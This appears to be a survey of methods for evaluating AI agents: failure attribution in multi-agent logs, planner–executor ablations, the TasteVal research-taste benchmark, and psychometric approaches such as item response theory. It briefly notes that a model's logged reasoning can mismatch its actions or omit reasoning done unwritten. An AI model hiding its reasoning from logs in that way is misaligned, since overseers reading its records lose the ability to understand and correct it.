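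After several rounds of refining the definitions, human annotators reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model reached 0.77 and made it possible to label more than 1,600 logs. A developer can use counts of these labels to decide what to work on, but the counts depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST types, including lost conversation history, apply only when the agents share one process, and don't arise when each agent keeps its own records.

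Neither the stage at which an agent failed nor the type of failure shows why it failed. An agent might repeat a step because it forgot the earlier attempt, misread the result or had no better idea.

### Finding the decisive step

A more ambitious aim is to find the step that made a run fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, provided the agents also acted correctly afterwards. If a run had several, they counted the earliest. Taken literally, this definition makes almost any first mistake decisive, because a run without later mistakes would normally succeed. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, and identified them by reading the logs rather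 than by correcting a step and running the system again.

Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers before discussing them. Language models did much worse. The best method for naming the right agent succeeded 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the right step, a different one, succeeded 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without giving the models the correct answer to the task. Averaged the same way, random guessing would have found the right step about 11.6% of the time. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the success rate was close to zero.

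Accuracy has since improved considerably:

| Share of decisive steps found | Automatically generated teams (up to 10 steps) | Magentic-One, a hand-built team (5–130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, judging step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| FALAT (June 2026) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP (October 2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

*FALAT* (2026) searches for the error by following the dependencies between steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SOAP but tests it on only half of the logs, so SOAP's lead over FALAT on the hand-built team is one or two logs. Both methods still miss the annotated step more than half the time.

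Scoring steps is difficult partly because the most visible error often comes after its cause. In one log that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. Those later steps look worse than the click. SOAP uses a language model's internal representations to score how unusual each step is. It then uses the model's attention (a measure of how much it draws on each earlier part of the text) to pass part of a later step's score back to the steps it depended on.

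The problem is worse when nothing visibly fails. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, notes that faulty runs often finish without any error message. An evaluator who searches a log for error messages will miss these failures and may blame harmless errors in other runs.

Locating errors roughly can be enough for some purposes. On the logs from Magentic-One, one of Zhang and colleagues' methods came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time. All three methods correctly identified which of the system's agents was most often at fault. So a profile of an agent's weaknesses over many runs can be more reliable than the diagnosis of any one run, as long as the wrong diagnoses don't all make the same mistake.

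### When graders disagree

Low accuracy may also reflect a problem with the answer key. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that some failures may have no single decisive step. Three experts independently annotated 289 logs for the paper and disagreed about the failure-inducing steps in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements were about how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who thinks they should have searched the web first will object to an early decision to write code, while one who accepts that decision will look for a fault in the code.

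In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated language models at this work because they accepted only one answer. When the researchers sampled a model's judgment several times, the samples included many of the steps that different experts had chosen. Several guesses are more likely to include a right answer than one, so this doesn't show that a developer can rely on any particular guess. But because the experts disagreed, accuracy against a single answer is a limited measure of a model's judgment.

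*Repair or Resample?* (2026) found somewhat more agreement. Its three annotators picked the same point of failure in 74% of 536 cases, but agreed on the complete label, including the type of failure, in only 39%.

Written rules can settle some disputes about which step caused a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its grader to choose the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but didn't, and to ignore later steps that only repeat the mistake. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows several steps to contribute to a failure and treats some first attempts as legitimate exploration. These rules could identify different steps in the same log. Annotators who follow one of them closely will agree more often, but that may be because they share a convention rather than because they have found the cause.

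### Reading very long logs

The longest runs produce more text than anyone can read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) introduced an open-source tool from AISI for such runs and tried it on a research run of almost 13 million tokens. Transect divides the log into turns, one for each output of the main agent, and places information about the run on a single timeline. Some of this information, such as token counts, messages from people and subagent launches, comes straight from the log. The rest comes from language models, which label each turn with an activity from a list defined by the evaluator. A reviewer can go from any label to the passage it describes.

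To check whether the labels were stable, Pilditch and colleagues had the same model label all 580 turns five times. It gave the same label all five times for about 82% of the turns. The researchers stress that this measures consistency, not accuracy. A model can make the same mistake five times, and only a comparison with independent human labels would reveal it.

Transect gives each turn one main label, so an activity that always accompanies something more prominent may never appear on the timeline. An evaluator who treated the timeline as a list of component capabilities could wrongly conclude that the agent lacked a skill it was using. Transect labels subagents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did. It can also show that an agent opened a file written in another session (a separately logged subagent, conversation or scheduled task), but that doesn't prove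 the agent used the contents. The purpose remained unclear in 558 of the 922 such cases in the run.

More detailed records would fill some of these gaps, but an agent's written reasoning does not fully explain why it acted. Cemri and colleagues found that mismatches between reasoning and action made up 13.2% of the failures in their data. Such a mismatch at least gives the reader a sign that the explanation is wrong. If a model does part of its reasoning without writing it down, the log may contain a plausible explanation and no sign that anything is missing.

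An honest explanation can also be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek tried a strong algorithm, measured it as slow and abandoned it. Someone reading the log might have concluded that the algorithm didn't suit the task. The researchers restarted the agent from the middle of the run with its code but without its memory or notes. It tried the same algorithm, implemented it correctly this time and did better than the original run.

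## Isolating one capability while the rest of the system is held fixed

When Li and colleagues restarted DeepSeek with its code but without its memory or notes, they changed one thing about the agent and kept the rest. Such an experiment can show what a part contributes more directly than a log can. An evaluator swaps one part of a system, leaves everything else alone, and compares the results on the whole task. Suppose Y(a, b) is the success rate with planner a and executor b, where the executor is the model that carries out the plan. The contribution of a better planner, a′, is then:

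$$\Delta = Y(a', b) - Y(a, b)$$

Both terms contain b, so the difference measures only what the new planner adds to a system with that particular executor.

### When the parts interact

Take an invented example with a weak and a strong version of each part:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 20% | 30% |
| Strong planner | 40% | 80% |

The strong planner adds 20 percentage points with the weak executor and 50 with the strong one. The two upgrades together add 60 points. A developer who upgrades the planner first will credit it with 20 points and the executor with 40. A developer who upgrades the executor first will credit the executor with 10 and the planner with 50. Both have done the sum correctly. The interaction between the parts is:

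$$I = 80 - 40 - 30 + 20 = 30$$

These 30 points appear only when both parts are strong, so they cannot be attributed to either part alone. Averaging over the two orders gives the planner 35 points and the executor 25. These are the Shapley values from game theory. They split the shared points equally by convention, and no experiment could show that this split is right.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. If the strong pair succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the better planner would double the success rate with either executor, but it would add 20 points with one and 30 with the other. A better planner also multiplies the success rate by the same factor with either executor in the simple model where every step must succeed and the steps are independent. One component can also compensate for another. If a strong executor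 can repair a poor plan, an evaluator who tests planners only with that executor may wrongly conclude that planning hardly matters.

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested real planner-executor pairs of models on 84 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. PEAR is mainly a security benchmark, but these results come from runs without attacks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system completed about 30% of the tasks, whether the executor was the same model or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, it completed about 50% even with the weaker executor. However, a generally stronger model was not always a better executor. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, the system completed 55% of the tasks when Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the executor, and 68% when the executor was the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

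That experiment also varied which agent had a memory of the task's earlier steps. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5 mini as executor, the success rate was 70% when neither had a memory, 87% when only the planner had one, and 85% when both did. Adding a memory to the executor did not raise the success rate when the planner already had one. Dong and colleagues did not test a memory in the executor alone, so one there could still be useful when the planner has none.

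### Planning and solving in MMAU

*MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark from Apple, includes tasks that test planning and solving separately. To test planning, each model writes a strategy for a problem, and a fixed solver receives that strategy. To test solving, the planner stays fixed and the solver varies. The benchmark uses this design on 261 programming-contest problems, with GPT-4 as the fixed planner or solver, and on 1,000 mathematics problems.

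A good plan raised the mathematics score of a weak model, Command R, from 8% to 33%, and that of the stronger Mixtral-8x22B from 50% to 60%. GPT-4o improved from 53.4% to 61.2% with a plan it had written itself. Since no other model helped, this gain must have come from splitting the task into two stages. A two-stage test can therefore overestimate how well a model performs when it isn't told to plan first. It can also understate the differences between planners, because the solver is given the original problem and can ignore a bad plan.

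MMAU scores reasoning and planning separately, but both scores include the same results from the planner test. They differ only because of a multiple-choice task about the order in which to use tools. In the prompt for this task, the model is invited to explain its thinking for the reasoning score and asked for a concise answer for the planning score. The prompt's wording therefore accounts for the gap between Mixtral-8x22B's scores of 45% for reasoning and 38% for planning.

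### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) applied the method to AI research, to measure research taste separately from programming skill. It covered only the experimental part of research taste, which is how well a model designs experiments on a given problem and draws conclusions from the results.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports what happened. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment without seeing the code. A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

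The design works only if neither agent does the other's job, so two more language models check what the agents send each other. One checks every experiment description before the Coder sees it, and rejects any that dictate the code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other checks the Coder's reports and sends back any that interpret the results, suggest what to try next or reveal scores on the hidden test data. The Researcher can also ask a fifth agent about the Coder's progress, but that agent must not give research advice.

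The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder under the same budgets. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task.

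Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)},\qquad s=\min(s_{\text{expert}},\,s_{\text{model}})$$

Here s is the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores. C(s) is the full 40 hours for whichever finished lower, and for the other it is the time taken to first reach s. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers over a model's runs on each task and then over the tasks. Because the formula stops distinguishing between models that are far below or above the experts, they compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude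 Opus 5.0, then convert the results back to the human scale.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average it matched the best expert attempt in less than half the chip time. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. Scoring every model on the remaining seven barely changed Opus 5.5's result. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary.

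The multiplier is an average over several skills. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, yet its multiplier was 1.72. A high multiplier also does not imply originality. A language model classified 540 submissions from 18 models and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either.

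### One component, two trends

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which rescales the final score so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. It does not account for how long a run took.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
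| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier by about 60%. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both trends come from the same runs, but research taste appears to have begun improving much faster when judged by the compute multiplier alone and to have improved steadily when judged by the performance multiplier alone.

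They can differ this much because extra chip time brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.2 each time the hours double, from 0.4 after 5 hours to 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.2 ahead of the expert reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.2, so its compute multiplier is 2. A model that is always 0.4 ahead reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.4, for a compute multiplier of 4. The second model's final score is only 17% higher, but its compute multiplier is twice as large. If scores level off most sharply near the expert's result, the compute multiplier can grow faster and faster as models approach that level, even when final scores rise at a constant pace.

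The results also depend on the length of the budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated them as if runs had ended earlier, the recent doubling time of the compute multiplier lengthened and that of the performance multiplier shortened (to 10.5 months with a 5-hour budget), so the two trends were closer together.

A laboratory short of chips has good reason to prefer the compute multiplier, because it shows how much sooner a given result would arrive. The performance multiplier is more relevant to whether models find better solutions than experts do, and Opus 5.5's lead on that measure is small. The choice of multiplier also affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster compute trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research taste alone would make AI progress self-reinforcing rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation.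 It assumes that the trend continues and that abilities TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast.

### Supplying part of the answer

An evaluator can also supply a correct intermediate result, known as an oracle input, instead of swapping in a better partner. Yin and colleagues did this with two versions of a data analysis task. In the first, a model writes code and then answers questions about the code's output. In the second, it receives the output of correct code and only has to answer the questions. If a model scored 50% on the first version and 80% on the second, correct code would raise its score by 30 points. Similarly, AISI plans to start some runs of its next cyber range inside the network.

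Evaluators can also intervene less by giving the agent human hints. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had experts choose among actions that an agent had proposed, and used the amount of help to estimate how far the agent was from succeeding alone. A choice among eight options supplies up to three bits of information, so ten choices supply up to 30 bits. If only one option were right each time, an agent choosing at random would get all ten right about once in a billion runs. The number of bits measures how much help the agent needed, but an evaluator still has to work out which skill the help replaced.

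*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) combines an oracle input with a separate planning stage. It uses 100 large refactorings, averaging 92 files each, that improve a program's structure without altering what it does. Agents received either a detailed description of what the human developers had changed or a hint of about 38 characters naming an area to improve. The alignment score is the share of the developers' code-pattern changes that the agent reproduced, or zero if the agent broke the program's tests.

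| Alignment with the developers' choices | Hint only | Hint, then the agent's own plan | Hint, then the closest of five plans | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 10.7% |

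GPT-5.2 made most of the changes when it was told exactly what to change. Its low score with only a hint suggests that its main difficulty was deciding what to change. But the score measures agreement with one group of developers, so an equally good but different refactoring would earn little credit. Part of the 62-point gap may therefore reflect legitimate disagreement.

In the planning condition, the agent wrote a plan, and Thillen and colleagues then restarted it with instructions to carry out the plan. This nearly doubled GPT-5.2's alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved overall, because it reproduced more of the developers' changes (21% instead of 12%), but its programs passed the tests less often (57% instead of 66%). With a plan it edited more than twice as many lines, which gave it more chances to break something. MiniMax M2.7's score halved, though with 100 tasks the margins of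 error overlap. In the fourth condition, a language model that had seen the full description picked the best of five plans, which helped GPT-5.2 but not Sonnet 4.5. A separate planning stage also adds a restart and extra computation, so the plan itself may not account for the whole effect.

### Changing the scaffold

An evaluator can also keep the model and replace the scaffold. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 in a scaffold that required it to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. The model began to predict results in advance and to list conditions for abandoning an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, at 53% higher total cost, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Reducing the model's reasoning effort from the highest setting to the lowest cut its compute multiplier from 1.29 to 0.58,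 so measured taste depends partly on how much the evaluator lets the model reason.

A scaffold's contribution depends on the model, just as a planner's contribution depends on the executor. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes an experiment that forced agents to follow particular planning methods. Searching among alternatives, dividing the task into a hierarchy and following a predefined plan each worked best for some combinations of model and benchmark.

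### The fixed partner and the interface

TasteVal's multipliers apply to Researchers paired with Opus 4.8 as the Coder. GPT-4 was paired with a Coder about three years newer, so its score is a poor guide to what it could have done alone. It would take a test with a second Coder to show whether a better Coder helps weak Researchers most, by carrying out simple ideas more reliably, or strong ones, by making ambitious experiments feasible.

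Keeping the partner the same takes some care even within one experiment. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares ways of writing plans for web agents, and sets the executor to take its most likely action at every step, so random variation in the executor cannot be mistaken for a difference between plans. One style of plan may still be easier for the executor to follow than another.

The interface between the parts can exclude some of the skill the evaluator wants to measure. Researchers in TasteVal cannot look through the code or notice something odd in the raw output. They also have to write instructions complete enough for the Coder, a skill that a lone researcher might not need. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per run in the expert baseline and 0.5 per run with Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejected human descriptions were too vague, and rejections became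 much rarer as the experts gained practice. Since rejections used no chip time, Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back.

The interface can also provide help that real work would not. TasteVal lets Researchers check each attempt against a reliable score, whereas in open-ended research they usually have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

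The interface between two components can even change which one appears weaker. *Planner and Executor* (2025) connected the same two models in two ways, through written text and through a direct exchange of internal representations. With the direct exchange, the recorded rate of execution failures was higher than with text on all nine test sets, while the rate of planning failures was higher on six and lower on three.

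To check whether dividing the work had distorted their results, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do all the work itself, with six runs on each of the eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 as a Researcher with a separate Coder, a ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.67). This gives no evidence that the division matters, but the interval is wide enough to allow a substantial effect in either direction.

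Similar averages can also result from differences that cancel out. The lone agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it cost roughly half as much. Opus 4.8 was also an unusual case because its separate Coder was another copy of the same model at a slightly lower reasoning setting. A separate Coder would help more if the main model designed good experiments but programmed badly, and would hurt if the main model got its best ideas from working in the code.

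## Inferring abilities from scores on many tests

Swapping parts in and out of a system, as TasteVal does, requires new runs for every comparison. Psychologists have other methods that work on existing scores. These methods start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and are used to infer a smaller number of abilities that would explain the scores. Factor analysis needs only the table. Item response theory also assumes that a model's ability and a task's difficulty together determine the chance of success. Cognitive diagnosis also needs a list of the skills each task requires.

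### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains correlations between tests by unobserved variables, called factors, that affect several tests at once. It treats the score of model i on test j as a weighted sum:

$$x_{ij}=\lambda_{j1}f_{i1}+\dots+\lambda_{jk}f_{ik}+e_{ij}$$

Each f is the model's level on one factor. Each λ, called a loading, is the strength with which the test depends on that factor. The remainder e covers noise and anything specific to the test. An analyst proceeds as follows:

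1. Rescale every test to the same mean and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find loadings that would reproduce those correlations.
4. Decide how many factors to keep.
5. Look at which tests load on each factor and give it a name.

If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Suppose two coding tests correlate strongly with each other, as do two web-browsing tests, but coding and browsing scores are uncorrelated. One factor can't reproduce that pattern, so the analyst needs two.

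The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Naming the factors also takes judgment. With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the scores equally well, and the analyst chooses among them by convention, usually preferring a set in which each test depends mainly on one factor.

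### A dominant general factor

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 tests. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), scores on these tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with each other, and the general factor behind them correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters in a model.

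Later studies have mostly found one large factor as well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks. In that study, scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. But the study included correlations based on as few as five models, so this exception could be due to chance.

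These tables contain mostly question-and-answer tests. Zhu's table includes four "economic" benchmarks meant to represent professional work or the use of tools over several steps: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) and two tests of conversational agents. If working as an agent took a separate ability, these four might form their own factor. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. The four economic benchmarks then loaded on the same factor, but no standard rule justified keeping three factors.

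Zhu also tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically significant with the best-fitting methods, but three factors did worse than the average with methods that use decision trees. The gain was no larger for the economic benchmarks than for the rest. The scores therefore seem to have more than one dimension, but there is little sign that the extra dimensions are specific to agents. With only 96 configurations, parallel analysis could easily miss a modest agent factor.

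Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half of the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. The second, which was borderline significant, had positive weights on agent benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany, and negative weights on vision tests and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness". This is some evidence of a separate profile for agent work, although it could equally reflect one developer's priorities.

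Factor analysis can also describe how agents behave. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applied it to features of agents' logs and found six factors, including how much an agent analyses what it has observed before acting. These factors describe differences in working style rather than ability, since an agent can deliberate at length and still be wrong.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that agent i succeeds on task j is:

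$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Here θ is ability and β is difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% for a task one unit easier and 88% for a task two units easier. If every agent attempts every task, the Rasch model gives the same ranking as counting the tasks each one solves. The model is more useful when agents have taken different tests, because it can adjust for one agent's tasks being harder.

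Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a version of this idea to combine 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the cells in the full table. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. They set its α to 1 for a similar reason. The resulting numbers have no meaning on their own, but they can be used to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

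This method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. An index built largely from narrow tests can therefore indicate fairly well how long a task a model can complete, at least for automatically graded tasks.

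The index is less useful for finding particular weaknesses, because it gives each model only one number. Differences between a model's actual test scores and those expected from its capability estimate can be more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

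In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to four coding benchmarks for agents. They modeled an agent's ability as the sum of two abilities, one for the language model and one for the scaffold. This assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to ability whichever model it is used with. The gain in percentage points still depends on the starting chance of success, since one extra unit of ability raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 12% chance only to 27%. The sum predicted results nearly as well as a separate ability for each pairing of model and scaffold, although Ge and colleagues warn that this may change as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

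The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What was new to the predictor | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Best predictor | Fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
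| Pairings of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of new tasks from materials such as the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. Their predictions were very good for a new combination of a familiar model and scaffold, but much weaker for an unfamiliar benchmark. Predicting success on an unusual long project is closer to the unfamiliar benchmark case, and the evaluator won't have a reference solution to analyse.

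Researchers can also estimate several abilities from short questions and check whether the estimates predict results on whole tasks. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) wrote separate knowledge and reasoning questions for each of eight scientific domains. They estimated each model's two abilities in each domain, then used these estimates to predict success in agent runs. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

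This is encouraging for narrow tests, since questions designed around a domain's reasoning helped predict the results of whole runs in that domain. But the experiment covered only three language models and two scaffolds. The strongest model may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as skill with tools, and any such difference could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning if it followed a similar pattern across domains.

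### Cognitive diagnosis

Cognitive diagnosis estimates which skills an agent has, starting from a table of the skills that each task needs. Its simplest form treats each skill as present or absent and gives each task two error rates. An agent with all the required skills fails with probability s, a slip. An agent that lacks any of them succeeds with probability g, a guess:

$$P(\text{success on task } j)=\begin{cases}1-s_j & \text{with every required skill}\\ g_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

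For an agent, a "slip" could be a careless error, and a "guess" could be a way to reach the answer without the missing skill.

Take two skills, searching the web and writing spreadsheet formulas, and three tasks. The first is to look up a price, which needs search. The second is to add up a column of figures, which needs formulas. The third is to look up several prices and calculate the total in a spreadsheet, which needs both. If every task has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, the chances of success are:

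| Agent's skills | Look up a price | Add up a column | Look up prices and total them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Search only | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Formulas only | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose an agent succeeds at the first task and fails the other two. An agent with only search would produce this result 57.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). The probability is 12.8% for an agent with neither skill, 1.6% for one with only formulas and 0.9% for one with both. If the four possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is a 79% chance that the agent has only search and an 18% chance that it has neither skill. Three results are enough for a reasonable diagnosis because one task requires only search and another requires only formulas.

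If the first two tasks were replaced with two more that need both skills, an agent with neither skill, one with only search and one with only formulas would all succeed 20% of the time on every task. An evaluator could learn whether an agent had both skills, but if it didn't, no number of runs would show which it lacked.

If one task needs only search and the other two need both skills, the evaluator can tell whether an agent that can search can also use formulas. But an agent that can only use formulas gets the same scores as an agent with neither skill. One remedy is to give the agent the prices, as with the oracle inputs in the previous section, so that a task that needed both skills tests only formulas.

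Real tasks often combine skills. In *SkillFocus*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a table of this kind for four benchmarks to decide how to revise an agent's written instructions. At least 86% of tasks needed several capabilities on each of SearchQA (questions that require search), SpreadsheetBench (work on real spreadsheets) and LiveMath (research-level mathematics in multiple-choice form), compared with 36% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The average number of capabilities per task ranged from 1.3 on IFBench to 5.1 on LiveMath.

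Different capabilities usually applied to different sets of tasks, which makes the capabilities easier to separate. The labels were also useful, since shuffling them without changing the number of capabilities per task or tasks per capability lowered the agent's final accuracy by 11.1 to 20.2 percentage points. However, Wang and colleagues define a capability as a recurring requirement that better instructions can help an agent meet, such as checking which cells of a spreadsheet are in use. That is narrower than an underlying ability, so the percentages depend on how finely the method divides the work.

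Wang and colleagues score a capability by averaging results on all the tasks that need it, without modeling slips and guesses. This works for choosing what to revise, but it can understate a capability. In the example above, an agent with only search would average 55% on the two tasks that need search, because it usually fails the one that also needs formulas.

### Demand scales

Most skills are a matter of degree, so *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how much of each ability a question demands. It introduces 18 rubrics with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a person would take to answer it. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.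 On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike factor scores or the Capabilities Index, this number doesn't depend on which other models are in the table.

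The scales can explain seemingly contradictory results. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, while GSM8K questions typically demand level 2 and the OlymMATH questions demand around 4 or 5. Either score alone could give a misleading impression of how well the model reasons about mathematics.

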